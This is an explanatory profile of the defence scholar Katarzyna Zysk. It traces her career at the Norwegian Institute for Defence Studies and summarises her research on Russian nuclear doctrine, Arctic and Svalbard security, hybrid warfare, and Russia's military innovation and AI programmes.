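# Katarzyna Zysk: her career and her research on Russian military power and military AI

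## Who is Katarzyna Zysk, and what posts has she held?

Katarzyna Zysk is a scholar of Russian military strategy. Since 2007 she has worked at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies (Institutt for forsvarsstudier, IFS) in Oslo, where she is now a professor of international relations and contemporary history. The IFS is part of the Norwegian Defence University College (NDUC), which educates Norway's officers. Her IFS staff biography, *Katarzyna Zysk*, lists her fields as Russian doctrine and armed forces, nuclear and naval strategy, the security of the Arctic and the High North, and the role of AI and other new technologies in defence innovation.

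In this field, deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting, either by threatening unacceptable consequences or by making success look impossible. The High North is the Norwegian and NATO name for the European Arctic, including the Barents Sea and the Svalbard archipelago. Defence innovation is change in weapons, organisation and doctrine that alters how armed forces fight and makes them more effective. Rebuilding units and tactics around a new drone might qualify, but buying the drone alone does not. NATO uses the term "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs) for new technologies that may change warfare, such as AI, autonomy, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles.

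### From Poland to Norwegian archives

Zysk grew up in Poland and was still at school when communist rule collapsed. In an interview with the online publication E-International Relations, given while she was a visiting scholar at Stanford University in 2016–17, she said the order she had grown up in turned out to be "like a paper decoration" that dissolved overnight. She counted its end among the great fortunes of the twentieth century and said it taught her that political and social systems are more fragile than the people living in them think.

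Zysk became interested in security through history lessons at school, at a time when she was mainly occupied with art. The end of censorship had freed history teachers to discuss subjects the communist authorities had tightly controlled, including the events in Poland in the 1970s and 1980s and the imposition of martial law, and her teacher did so with passion. Because these events had affected people the pupils knew, security was never an abstract concept to her, she told E-International Relations. She credits those lessons with eventually leading her to her profession. She gave this account about 25 years later, and it explains her choice of subject better than it explains any particular view she holds about Russia.

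She completed a doctoral thesis on NATO enlargement in 2006. Janes, the defence-intelligence publisher, describes its subject more narrowly as enlargement to Eastern Europe. It is not clear which university awarded the doctorate. The biographies published by the IFS and her other affiliated organisations don't mention the university or her earlier degrees, and E-International Relations mentions only an academic background in international relations and international history. She published in a University of Warsaw journal in 2005, but that is weak evidence that she studied there, since scholars often write for the journals of universities they never attended.

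*Norwegia wobec polskich aspiracji euroatlantyckich w latach 1989-1995* (Zyśk, 2007) examined how Norway responded to Poland's wish to join NATO. Zysk signed the article Bożena K. Zyśk, using another given name and the Polish spelling of her surname, and gave Oslo as her location. It cites interviews held in Oslo in May and June 2004, two years before she finished her doctorate, so it probably draws on her doctoral research.

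Zyśk's main claim is that the Norwegian government and the political circles around it were reserved, even sceptical, about NATO's eastward enlargement until the second half of 1994, although many people believed Norway had firmly supported it from the start. This was partly because Norwegian officials did not want Moscow to see closer ties with Central Europe as a Western advance towards its borders, and they feared giving an argument to Russian politicians who opposed normal relations with the West. When Poland offered NATO the use of its training grounds and bases in September 1992, the Norwegian Foreign Ministry found the offer awkward because Russian troops were still leaving Polish territory and acceptance might have looked like a first step to membership.

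Officials in Oslo also reasoned that enlargement would spread the same forces over more territory, because NATO countries were cutting their defence budgets and none seemed willing to pay for new commitments. They thought Norway could then expect less help in a crisis, and that Article 5, the treaty's promise of collective defence, would lose some of its value. Poland worried them most because of its size. Its entry could pull allied attention, especially American attention, towards the Baltic and away from the Norwegian and Barents Seas. But Poland, like Norway, cared more about defending territory than about NATO operations elsewhere, so they also saw it as a possible ally in arguments inside the alliance.

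According to Zysk, Norway changed its position because of the United States. Once Washington had decided to press ahead, Norway could no longer put the question off. Norwegian officials concluded that a somewhat weaker NATO was acceptable, because the alternative was an alliance in which the Americans lost interest. Much of the evidence comes from inside the government: Foreign Ministry memoranda, reports from Norway's delegation at NATO headquarters, Defence Ministry papers and interviews with former officials. These sources are strong evidence of what Norwegian officials thought, but weaker evidence of Russian motives, which appear largely as Norwegian diplomats understood them. In December 1994, for example, Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, refused to sign an agreement he had already negotiated with NATO, and the Norwegians present thought this was partly political theatre. In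 her later work, Zysk turned from Norway's view of Russia to Russian strategy.

### A research institute inside a defence college

The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies describes its research as academically independent. It has three centres: one for Norwegian and European security policy, which covers Russia and the High North; one for international security, with an emphasis on the great powers; and one for relations between the armed forces and society. Its parent, the NDUC, is much larger. The college's web page for *Alliances and the arms industry in small states* (2025), a paper in the institute's series, lists the units that carry out the college's research: the army, naval and air force academies, the staff college, a school for cyber engineers, a school of languages and intelligence, and the institute itself.

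The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies is independent in its academic judgement, but not in its funding or administration. According to its annual report, *Årsmelding 2023*, the institute is based in Akershus Fortress in Oslo, has no administration of its own and relies on the college's central staff. It had 45 employees at the end of 2023, with 27 in permanent posts and 17 working on projects. The Ministry of Defence pays for some of the research through competitive calls, including a long-running programme on Norwegian security policy. The Research Council of Norway, a civilian funder, supports several of the projects on Russia.

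Staff at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies (IFS) spend much of their time teaching. Its researchers teach future officers from bachelor's to master's level and supervise around 20 master's theses a year. The institute also runs a senior course of about three months for people in key positions, which it held twice in 2023, each time with ten military and twenty civilian participants. The master's electives it was responsible for that year included one on Russian defence and security policy and another on deterrence and technological development, both close to Zysk's own subjects.

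Zysk writes as an academic, largely in journals and reports that anyone can read and dispute, and her conclusions are not statements of Norwegian policy. The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies also seems willing to publish on awkward subjects. Its 2023 paper series included one issue on whether Norwegians can be sure of the integrity of their ministry officials and another, by the institute's director, on whether long-term defence planning is a system or a ritual. But a defence institute in Oslo has obvious reasons to study Russia as a military problem, and this one lists developments that directly affect Norway first among its research areas. That focus shapes which questions its researchers ask, even when nobody interferes with their conclusions.

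### Posts in Oslo

Zysk was an associate professor for her first decade at the IFS, and E-International Relations listed her under that title in 2016–17. Her biographies do not date her promotion to full professor, but the UK Parliament's record of her oral evidence on 10 May 2023 lists her as a full professor.

Her first senior management post was as acting dean of the NDUC in 2016. The historian Kjell Inge Bjerga was the permanent dean from 2014 to 2017, according to the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies' *Kjell Inge Bjerga*, so she stood in during his term. She spent the academic year 2016–17 abroad, so she was most likely acting dean earlier in 2016. This was before the 2018 reform, which brought all the armed forces' accredited teaching into a single college.

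Bjerga became director of the IFS in 2017, and Zysk was deputy director from that year until 2021. She was also director of research from 2017 to 2019, then head of the Centre for Security Policy from 2019 to 2021. The IFS biography of her lists these two posts without dates, so the dates come from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. In 2018, while she was director of research, the IFS set up a programme on Russian security and defence policy, which later housed the institute's project on AI in the Russian military.

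No biography of Zysk lists a management post after 2021. Demand for the Russia specialists at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies (IFS) rose sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The institute counted 1,115 news items mentioning it in 2022 and 605 in 2023, and acknowledged that this much outreach had cut into its scholarly publishing. Zysk regularly comments for outlets including the *New York Times*, the BBC World Service, *Le Monde* and *Die Zeit*, and has contributed to television documentaries.

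### Visiting posts, affiliations and languages

In 2016–17 Zysk was at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and then at the University of Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre. She has also been a visiting fellow at the US Naval War College's Center for Naval Warfare Studies, where she worked closely with the War Gaming Department, which runs exercises in which players make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated conflict. She also spent time at Sciences Po, the Paris Institute of Political Studies. Her biographies don't give dates for her stays at the Naval War College and Sciences Po.

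The sources also differ on what to call these stays. The Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies calls her a visiting fellow at all of these institutions. Janes refers to visiting professorships, as do ICDS's *Katarzyna Zysk*, a biography that the Estonian think tank updated in March 2026, and Nordiske Mediedager's *Katarzyna Zysk*, a speaker's profile from a Norwegian media conference. E-International Relations, writing while she was at Stanford, called her a visiting scholar there and a visiting fellow at Oxford. bepress' *About Katarzyna Zysk*, a profile on a platform for academic publications, has "visiting scholar" for both universities and "research fellow" for the Naval War College. These titles differ in rank, since a visiting professorship is normally a professorial appointment, while a visiting scholar or fellow is usually a guest researcher. Her own institute's wording is the safer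 choice because it agrees on rank with the account written while she was at Stanford.

Sources also differ on her role in the Arctic Security Initiative of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The IFS and ICDS list it among her visiting posts, while the Atlantic Council describes her as a member.

Her main think-tank post outside Norway is as a nonresident senior fellow of the Atlantic Council, based in Oslo. According to the IFS, she is also in the core group of the Russia Transatlantic Forum at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, though Janes describes that role in the past tense. She belongs to the International Military Council on Climate and Security and to Collegium Civitas, a private university in Warsaw. She has served on the advisory board of the Transatlantic Deterrence Dialogue Initiative. The Atlantic Council and bepress also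 list her on the governing board of the European Initiative for Security Studies, but her institute's page does not, so she may have left it.

She is also a member of The Russian Hybrid Intelligence State, a three-year project on the relationship between intelligence and politics in Russia. Her IFS colleague Jardar Østbø leads the project, and the Research Council of Norway funds it. Work was due to begin in 2024.

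Zysk is fluent in English, French, Norwegian, Polish and Russian. The 2007 article already combined Norwegian government files with Polish newspapers and scholarship. She can read without translation the doctrine, official statements and military journals in which Russian officers and officials set out their ideas about war.

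## What has she argued about Russian strategy, nuclear weapons and the Arctic?

Zysk told E-International Relations in 2016–17 that Russia's leaders believe that great powers still run world politics and that a country's influence depends directly on its armed forces. She said they blamed military weakness for Russia's repeated setbacks after the Soviet Union collapsed.

That belief helps explain why Russia kept rearming when it could hardly afford to. The economy shrank by 3.7 per cent in 2015 and the government cut the defence budget, but Zysk expected it to keep putting defence ahead of welfare, health care and education, whoever was president of the United States. In *Russia's Military Build-Up in the Arctic*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, Zysk (2020) also pointed to domestic motives: the arms industry has a stake in the spending, and the military is one of the few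 successes the leadership can show the public.

### Sabotage, pressure and the threat of force

Zysk uses "New Generation Warfare", one of several names for the approach, to describe how Russia combines military power with economic pressure, cyberattacks, propaganda, psychological operations and the exploitation of popular protest. The chief of Russia's General Staff, Valerii Gerasimov, wrote in 2013 that non-combat methods outweigh military ones by four to one in achieving political goals. The approach is meant to get around the West's technological superiority and attack its weak points cheaply. Public opinion is an obvious target because democratic governments depend on it when they make decisions.

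Zysk argues that the army matters a great deal, though Gerasimov's ratio might suggest otherwise. Strong armed forces discourage the victim from hitting back, so Russia can use its non-military tools at less risk, and they put a threat behind any demand it makes. The non-military tools may achieve the political goal by themselves, and if they don't, they can still weaken the opponent before an invasion.

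In *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Amendments*, written for the United States Institute of Peace in January 2025, Zysk argued that Russia was using both sabotage in Europe and nuclear threats to frighten Europeans and make their governments less willing to help Ukraine. Russian intelligence services had used established spies and newly recruited locals to set fires, try to damage transport networks and water supplies, and carry out assassinations. In her view, American nuclear weapons had kept Russia from openly attacking a NATO country but could not stop attacks below the level of open war. She expected more such attacks because Russia was fighting and rebuilding its forces at the same time and had few other ways to influence Western decisions.

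By October 2026 she thought the attacks had changed what Europeans would put up with. In *Defence researcher* (Jonassen, 2026), a High North News interview at the Arctic Circle conference in Reykjavik, she described Russia's approach as "salami tactics", in which Russia takes a small hostile step, sees whether the opponent strikes back, and takes another if it can bear the consequences. She gave the example of Germany, where there had been three years of incidents involving drones and explosives. She thought any of them would probably have caused a stronger reaction in the first year of the war. She called the process "a conditioning to war" and said that Russia might eventually do something NATO would have to treat as an Article 5 attack.

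Her view of secrecy in Russian operations seems to have shifted. In 2020 she wrote that Russia could use civilian ships and facilities in the Arctic for operations it could plausibly deny. In 2026 she said that each of Russia's attacks tests how much its opponent will tolerate, so hiding them was not the point.

The weakest part of this argument is Zysk's claim that Russia finds the consequences of the attacks acceptable. She inferred this from the fact that the attacks have continued, and qualified it with "presumably". She also said it was hard to know whether a strong NATO reaction to the first incident would have made Russia back down or escalate.

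Other analysts have drawn the same inference. A *Foreign Affairs* essay excerpted in Political Wire's *Russia's Hybrid War Has Entered a Dangerous New Phase* (2026) argues that Putin has every reason to continue as long as he loses no more than a drone with each provocation. *The Russian Military Campaign Against Europe* (Glynn, 2026) describes Russia as operating in a war framework while Europe remains in a peace framework. This is close to Zysk's 2025 complaint that Western governments separate peace, crisis and war too rigidly.

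Dickinson (2026), in *As pressure mounts on Putin, Russia is escalating against Ukraine's allies*, put more weight on Russian weakness, arguing that Putin went after Ukraine's supporters because his army was struggling to advance and Ukraine was striking more targets inside Russia. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for NATO. Imposing tougher consequences should help if Russia attacks because it faces few now, but may not be enough if it attacks because it is failing in Ukraine.

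### When might Russia use nuclear weapons?

Russia keeps a large stock of nonstrategic, or tactical, nuclear weapons, which are generally shorter-range weapons meant for a battlefield or a regional war. In *Nonstrategic nuclear weapons in Russia's evolving military doctrine*, Zysk (2017) asked why Russia still needed so many after modernising its conventional forces. She argued that they began as a stopgap to make up for Russia's weakness after the Soviet collapse until it could build precise conventional weapons. But Russia then kept them alongside conventional and non-military options, and she argued that their role had, if anything, grown.

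A year later, in *Escalation and Nuclear Weapons in Russia's Military Strategy*, Zysk (2018) defended a disputed assessment of how Russia might use them. Many American officials and analysts believed that Russia had a strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate". If a conventional war was going badly, Russia would fire one or a few nuclear weapons so that its opponent, fearing worse, would stop fighting on Russian terms. This assessment had helped to justify new American nuclear weapons. According to the abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, Zysk found support for it in strategic documents and official statements, in the weapons Russia bought and deployed, and in how its forces operated.

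In *Russia and Conventional Deterrence*, Schneider (2018), a former Pentagon official who takes a hard line on Russia, quoted Zysk's summary of the critics' case. The critics said that neither Russian doctrine nor exercises contained evidence of such a strategy. They thought it irrational, because a limited strike could quickly lead to global nuclear war, and incompatible with Russia's growing interest in conventional deterrence.

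Zysk's 2020 paper offers good evidence against the claim that there is nothing in the documents. It notes that Russia's 2017 naval doctrine describes showing a readiness to use nonstrategic nuclear weapons in an escalating conflict as "an effective deterrent factor", and envisages using them to inflict critical damage on an enemy fleet. These passages show that Russian planners take the option seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of when, or whether, a Russian president would order a strike.

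In CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* (2016), the Russia specialist Olga Oliker instead found the evidence that Russia had lowered its threshold for nuclear use "far from convincing" and thought Russia was mainly trying to exploit its status as a nuclear power. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that Russian doctrine points to a higher threshold, that improving conventional forces reduced the need for early nuclear use, and that the Putin regime did not appear suicidal enough to risk all-out war with NATO. The dispute was still going on in September 2022, when CNAS's *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy* described views of Russian strategy ranging from a hidden plan for early nuclear use to a mainly defensive deterrent.

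Much of this disagreement is about whether better conventional weapons replace nuclear ones. Zysk thinks Russia uses each to strengthen the other, and the war in Ukraine has tended to support her view. Russian officials had hoped that quadrupling their non-nuclear strategic weapons by 2021 would give them "full non-nuclear deterrence". Zysk warned in 2020 that any shift to non-nuclear deterrence depended on what the economy could supply, and in 2025 she reported that Russia had fallen short and then used up many of its long-range missiles in Ukraine. Russia has not used nuclear weapons there, but this is weaker evidence about her 2018 argument, which concerned a war against an opponent of comparable strength.

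In November 2024 Putin approved amendments to Russia's nuclear doctrine. In her USIP analysis, Zysk compared them with the earlier conditions for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons:

| Document | Condition for nuclear use after a conventional attack |
|---|---|
| Doctrine of 2000 | Large-scale aggression in situations critical to national security |
| Military doctrines of 2010 and 2014 | A threat to the very existence of the state |
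| Nuclear deterrence principles of 2020 | A threat to the very existence of the state |
| Amendments of 2024 | A critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

She accepted that the 2024 wording suggests a lower threshold for nuclear use than the wording it replaced. But the 2024 wording closely resembles the text of 2000, and she doubted that Russia had ever meant "existence of the state" as narrowly as Western readers assumed. Her best evidence is a 2019 nuclear exercise whose scenario for nuclear use, according to a Russian general, involved a threat to the state's "sovereignty and territorial integrity", nearly the same phrase that entered the doctrine five years later.

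Zysk does not name a fixed point at which Russia would use nuclear weapons. She thinks Moscow keeps the conditions vague on purpose, and that a leader who had decided to use them would not feel bound by a published document. In her view, the amendments were mainly an attempt to revive threats that had stopped working. Early in the war, she argued, fear of escalation helped persuade NATO countries to rule out sending troops or enforcing a no-fly zone, and to delay weapons deliveries. But Russia's first threats were so extreme that it had little room to raise them as the war went on. It is hard to know how much of the early caution was due to these threats, since Western governments had other reasons to avoid a war with Russia.

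Other specialists have taken the amendments more seriously. CISAC's *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?* calls them "more meaningful" than the changes of 2010 and 2020, but suggests that they may stretch Russian policy too far to be credible. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from August 2025, links changes in declared policy since 2020 to real military worries. One is that better air and missile defences in Europe could thwart a small, calibrated nuclear strike and push Russia towards a larger one. If that is right, treating the changes mainly as intimidation could miss a real shift in Russian planning.

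### Two readings of the Arctic build-up

The Arctic is the main base for Russia's nuclear-armed submarines, most of which belong to the Northern Fleet on the Kola Peninsula, close to Norway. Russia has expanded its forces and bases across the region since 2008, and Western observers have long disagreed about why. Zysk called two of their explanations "inaccurate" in 2020, as she had in 2016–17. One is the alarmist view that Russia is preparing to win a war of expansion. The other is that it is making modest repairs after the decay of the 1990s, mostly for surveillance, policing and safety.

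Published assessments are often less extreme than these two camps. Chatham House (2019) judged the build-up defensive, "at least for now". The National Interest's *How Russia's Military Buildup Is Changing the Arctic* describes it as primarily offensive, because its defences protect missiles that can hit NATO allies and the United States.

Zysk thought Russia saw different threats in different parts of its Arctic, while both sides were treating the region as a single place. In the west, where Russia borders NATO members and bases its Northern Fleet, it sees immediate threats. In the central and eastern Arctic it mostly expects threats later, and the new bases there, such as the one on Wrangel Island, looked largely defensive to her in 2020. Offensive training near Norway is therefore weak evidence of what Russia intends several thousand kilometres to the east.

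She also thought each side was considering only half of Russian policy. Russia was arming, but it had good reasons to keep the region calm. It benefited from the law of the sea, which gives it huge maritime zones, needed foreign money and technology to develop the region, and did not want to attract more NATO forces. She wrote that before 2014 Russia had been racing "self-created phantoms", because it saw a military contest in the Arctic where there was none. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened the case for expecting restraint, as Western sanctions expanded and Finland and then Sweden joined NATO.

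Defence is especially hard to distinguish from offence in the case of the submarines. Russia relies on them for a second strike, or retaliation after a nuclear attack, so protecting them is the Northern Fleet's first priority. Its plan for protecting them is called the bastion defence. In a serious crisis, Zysk expected Russia to try to control parts of the Barents and Norwegian Seas, possibly including Svalbard and Bear Island, which belong to Norway. Farther south, as far as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, it would try to stop NATO from operating freely. Norway would experience these actions as an attack even if Russia regarded them as defensive.

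Russian pilots have also practised attacks on Norwegian targets. In March 2017 nine warplanes simulated a strike on a Norwegian intelligence radar station at Vardø, near the Russian border. Two months later Russian aircraft rehearsed attacks on a NATO naval force in the Norwegian Sea and on intelligence installations around Bodø.

Zysk thought the Russian Navy was weaker than its leaders wanted. Shipyards were late with large surface ships, plans for a new aircraft carrier had stalled, and in 2018 the floating dock used to repair the navy's only carrier sank, damaging the ship. Russia responded by putting long-range cruise missiles on smaller, cheaper vessels. She thought financial and industrial problems might limit the build-up further, especially in the central and eastern Arctic.

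### Why a war elsewhere could spread north

Zysk thought a major war was unlikely to start in the Arctic. She was more concerned that a war between Russia and NATO in the Baltic or Black Sea region would spread there. Russia would expect attacks on the Kola bases, so it would send its submarines to sea and set up the bastion defence early. It could also use the Northern Fleet to put pressure on NATO and end the war before the alliance could mobilise its greater resources. Fighting at sea might seem safer to Moscow than striking an opponent's homeland.

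Her main evidence comes from Russian exercises. During Zapad-2009, a large exercise on Russia's western border, a parallel exercise, Ladoga, extended the simulated front for 1,500 kilometres, from Belarus to the Barents Sea. After Kavkaz-2012, which simulated a conflict on the southern border, Russian forces went straight into an exercise on the Kola Peninsula in which nuclear submarines put to sea under protection. Russia officially treats many such exercises as separate, which, Zysk noted, keeps each one below the size at which Russia must invite foreign observers.

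Russia's exercises show what its military is preparing to do, but Russia may never choose to do it. Zysk considered whether the whole Arctic build-up was a show to divert Western attention, and rejected the idea because Russia had spent far too much on it for that. Real operations have also connected the regions. In 2016–17, she pointed out that Russia had sent a brigade based near the Norwegian border to fight in eastern Ukraine.

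Zysk gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into the Arctic on 3 May 2023, according to the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The UK Parliament listing gives the date as 10 May, which is probably when the transcript was published. After the inquiry, the committee's chair, Lord Ashton, called for preparation for a "much more contested" Arctic, High North News reported in *Lords Detect a More Demanding Arctic*. That is close to her view, but the committee also drew on visits to Norway and Finland, so it is hard to tell how much her evidence influenced it.

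### Svalbard

In 2016–17 Zysk singled out Svalbard as an exception to the Arctic's low risk of conflict. The archipelago is Norwegian territory, but a 1920 treaty gives citizens of its member states, now more than 40, equal rights to live and do business there. Russia has long kept a mining community on the islands. The treaty also forbids naval bases, fortifications and any use of the islands for war. It allows some military visits, although it is sometimes described as banning them all.

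Russia disputes how Norway exercises its authority on Svalbard, whose location matters to both sides. The archipelago lies about 800 miles from the Northern Fleet's home port area at Murmansk, Haseldine notes in the *Spectator*, and it flanks the passage the fleet uses to reach the North Atlantic. Hybrid CoE's *Hybrid threats in high latitudes* describes how Moscow uses information campaigns, threatening behaviour at sea and surprise visits to challenge Norway without open conflict. Zysk has described similar methods elsewhere in Europe.

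Her latest work on the islands is "Svalbard's Deterrence Gap", which the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies lists as a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*. The title suggests that she sees a weakness in how Norway and NATO protect the archipelago. NATO's Article 5 covers Svalbard, but the Svalbard Treaty limits the defences Norway can build there, and small provocations may never seem serious enough to bring in the alliance. A larger Norwegian military presence, however, could give Moscow a new reason to accuse Norway of breaking the treaty, and Peifer (2026), in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, argues for keeping the islands demilitarised.

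## How did she come to write about military AI?

Zysk doesn't seem to have explained publicly why she took up military AI. Her publications suggest she came to it gradually, through an older interest in how armed forces change and alongside colleagues she already knew from that field. Her first long treatment of the subject appeared in December 2020.

### From military reform to new technology

The earliest clear step is "Managing Military Change in Russia", her chapter in Bekkevold, Bowers and Raska's *Security, Strategy and Military Change in the 21st Century* (2015). She examined what had driven and hindered reform of the Russian armed forces, both in national strategy and inside the military, and how far Russia was copying foreign ideas and weapons. She expected economic problems to hinder further innovation, and she thought the political and legal system helped lobby groups hide their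 activities, which wasted resources and encouraged corruption. She named much the same obstacles when she wrote about AI five years later.

While Zysk was at Stanford in 2016–17, E-International Relations asked her which research in her field she found most exciting. She chose research on how an "increasingly wired world" was changing war through new technologies and new roles for information and social interaction. The abstract of her March 2017 seminar there, CISAC's *Russia’s Evolving Military Strategy* (2017), also mentions "disruptive technologies". She was writing a book about Russian military strategy at the time.

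She did not mention AI on either occasion, and the abstract gives examples such as disinformation, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, so this hardly counts as an early interest in AI. But when she wrote about AI-enabled influence operations in 2020, she said they exploited "new forms and roles of information and social interaction", which is very close to her Stanford answer.

In the interview, she also said that the military reforms had worked because Russia's leaders were determined enough to override a conservative defence establishment, which had successfully resisted change in the 1990s. In 2020 she explained the push for new technology in the same way.

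### The defence innovation project

From 1 March 2018 to 1 May 2021, Zysk headed the project that led to her work on AI, according to the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies' *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution*. So she had taken up the subject by early 2018, almost three years before her article came out. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a popular name for a wave of change driven by much the same technologies that NATO calls emerging and disruptive. The project compared how large and small states were bringing these technologies into their armed forces.

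She edited it with two of the three editors of the 2015 book, Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore and Ian Bowers of the Royal Danish Defence College. Richard Bitzinger, also of RSIS, joined them in writing the introduction. The overlap in editors is the best evidence that she reached AI through the study of military change, since the same small group had moved from one subject to the other.

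In November 2019 RSIS, the Norwegian institute and a security institute at Kiel University held a two-day workshop in Singapore. Participants discussed how AI and autonomous weapons might shape future wars, and how to balance rapid development with ethics, safety and reliability, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Defence* (2019). This was probably the 2019 workshop that led to the project's essays, because it had the same organisers. RSIS does not mention Zysk, so its account suggests that her institute was interested in military AI but does not show what part she played in the discussions.

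The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published the essays as a special issue, and they were then republished as a book, Raska, Zysk and Bowers's *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution* (2022). They cover the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Scandinavia, as well as naval warfare. Raska argued that AI was driving a new "revolution in military affairs", a period in which technology transforms how wars are fought. Bowers and Sarah Kirchberger were more sceptical, and thought the new technologies would intensify the contest for control of the sea without changing its basic nature. Zysk's findings on Russia are closer to their view.

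### What did she ask in 2020, and how did she find out?

Her own essay, *Defence innovation and the 4th industrial revolution in Russia*, set out three research questions:

1. How was Russia pursuing breakthrough technologies, and was this changing its habit of directing innovation from the top?
2. How far did the technologies strengthen both its symmetric capabilities, which match an opponent's forces with similar ones, and its asymmetric means, which exploit the opponent's weaknesses?
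3. What did they do for Russia's position in its competition with other great powers?

She thought Russia was acting out of fear as well as ambition. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitrii Rogozin said in 2012 that, after 20 years of stagnation, Russia would find it hard to catch up with Western weapons by ordinary means. Breakthrough technologies offered a shortcut. Soviet strategists had also taught that new technology could abruptly change how wars are won, and Russia's leaders worried that a rival would benefit first. She wrote that, from Moscow, joining the race looked "less a choice than an existential inevitability". She returned to this theme in 2023 in an episode of the podcast This Means War, *Why military AI development is a necessity not a choice*.

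The leadership hoped for an economic return too. In 2016 Putin ordered the defence industry to raise its share of civilian and dual-use products from 16.8 per cent to 30 per cent by 2025, and to as much as 50 per cent by 2030.

Zysk relied on open sources, most of them in Russian. She read government documents, published interviews with officials and officers, and articles in military and civilian journals and newspapers, some close to the government and others independent. She acknowledged that these sources had drawbacks, because Russia keeps many projects secret during development and publicises others to send a signal abroad, sometimes exaggerating what the technology can do.

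Her remedy was to compare unrelated sources from inside and outside the government. This is a sensible way to catch exaggeration, but it doesn't help much with secrecy, because a well-hidden project leaves no sources to compare. Some of her figures, such as the number of organisations working with the main military research campus, come only from the Russian authorities.

### State-run innovation

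Zysk found that Russia's usual method was to set up state-run innovation centres and bring civilian scientists and private companies into them. In 2012 it created the Advanced Research Foundation, which Russians widely compared to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky, long-term research. The foundation was slow to produce ideas of its own, and some of its best-known projects had started elsewhere. The space corporation Roskosmos had developed the Fedor robot, and Soviet researchers had experimented with "liquid breathing" technology in the 1980s.

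The foundation later expanded into AI, quantum computing and automated decision-making. It also developed Marker, an unmanned ground combat vehicle meant to navigate on its own and work with other unmanned systems, and was testing it by 2020. Zysk called the foundation's record mixed and thought it was too early for a final judgement.

In 2018 Russia added Era, a "technopolis", or technology campus, that works directly for the armed forces. Era was supposed to shorten the time between a scientific discovery and a usable weapon by putting researchers, arms manufacturers and private companies in the same place. Russia planned to assemble about 2,000 military scientists there.

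The Soviet Union also had science cities. Zysk thought the new element was cooperation with private business, which Russia had partly copied from the United States and perhaps from China. The official figures she cites suggest that Era had little such cooperation. Of the 257 organisations working with the campus, 80 per cent belonged to the military-industrial complex, 18 per cent were scientific institutions and 2 per cent were non-profits. Few appear to have been the civilian technology companies whose skills Russia most needed.

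The foundation's budget was also very small, at $50–60 million a year. DARPA's was $3.4 billion in 2019, roughly 60 times as much. Wages and many other costs are lower in Russia, so the real gap was smaller than the dollar figures suggest, but still huge. In 2017 the foundation's budget fell from 3.8 billion to 3.4 billion roubles. A year later, in the decree establishing Era, Putin said that the foundation should also help pay for the campus's main projects.

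Russia was short of people too. More than half of its 1,300 defence enterprises lacked staff, according to a Defence Ministry adviser, and fewer than 4 per cent of the industry's specialists were under 30. Seventy per cent of its researchers with doctorates were over 60. Replacing them would be difficult, since less than 1 per cent of Russian graduates had degrees in information technology or related fields, and more than half of Russians aged 18 to 24 told pollsters in 2019 that they were considering leaving the country for good.

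Russia created some of the obstacles itself. Before 2013 it had bought Israeli drones and ordered French assault ships, partly so that its own industry could learn from them. New military leaders then promised to favour domestic suppliers. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western sanctions cut off more foreign technology, including German diesel engines and electronic components. Ukraine had been supplying Russia with gas turbines.

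Zysk also blamed corruption, weak property rights and the growing role of the state, which by then accounted for about 70 per cent of the economy. State companies could count on government money and had little reason to take risks. Although Putin could order the creation of a research campus, he couldn't make the bureaucracy below him inventive.

### Ahead in missiles, behind in AI

Zysk compared two technologies in detail. She considered Russia a world leader in hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Russia had worked on missile technology consistently since the 1980s, so it was building on an existing strength. In December 2019 it announced the deployment of Avangard, a vehicle that a long-range missile carries up and releases to glide towards its target. Two shorter-range weapons, the naval Tsirkon and the air-launched Kinzhal,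 seemed to be in advanced development.

These missiles were meant mainly to get past American missile defences, which Moscow feared could weaken its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Some experts thought the missiles solved a problem that didn't exist. Zysk was more worried about hypersonic missiles with conventional warheads. Defending against them might be so expensive that attacking first would become more attractive, making a crisis more dangerous.

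The Russian authorities admitted that they were far from leading in AI, but they still gave it high priority. Putin expected AI to add 1.2 per cent a year to global economic growth, and Zysk thought it might give Russia, which couldn't match American forces directly, a cheaper way to compete with the United States. There was also the fear that an adversary with better AI could win before a war had officially begun.

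She found that Russia was mostly adding AI to the forces it already had. She gave examples from drones, ground robots, unmanned boats and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and cited reports of work on AI for controlling air defences. She also described drones and other devices that imitated mobile phone masts. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine and Syria to frighten and demoralise opposing fighters with messages that sometimes included details about their families. It apparently used similar methods on NATO soldiers in the Baltic states.

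It is often unclear how much AI these examples involve. A device that imitates a phone mast doesn't need AI to send a threatening message, and Poseidon was still in development. As of May 2020, Russia had no attack drones. Zysk claimed that AI was already having an operational effect on Russia's nuclear, conventional and non-military capabilities, but her evidence for this is thinner than her evidence on missiles.

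In 2020 Zysk concluded that, overall, the new technologies had improved Russian capabilities gradually, without fundamentally changing how Russia fights. She thought Russia was unlikely to become a global leader in them, though she did not rule out a sudden breakthrough. Almost any outcome other than such a breakthrough would fit her conclusion about gradual change. Her claim that Russia lagged behind the United States and China, and would struggle to catch up, is easier to test.

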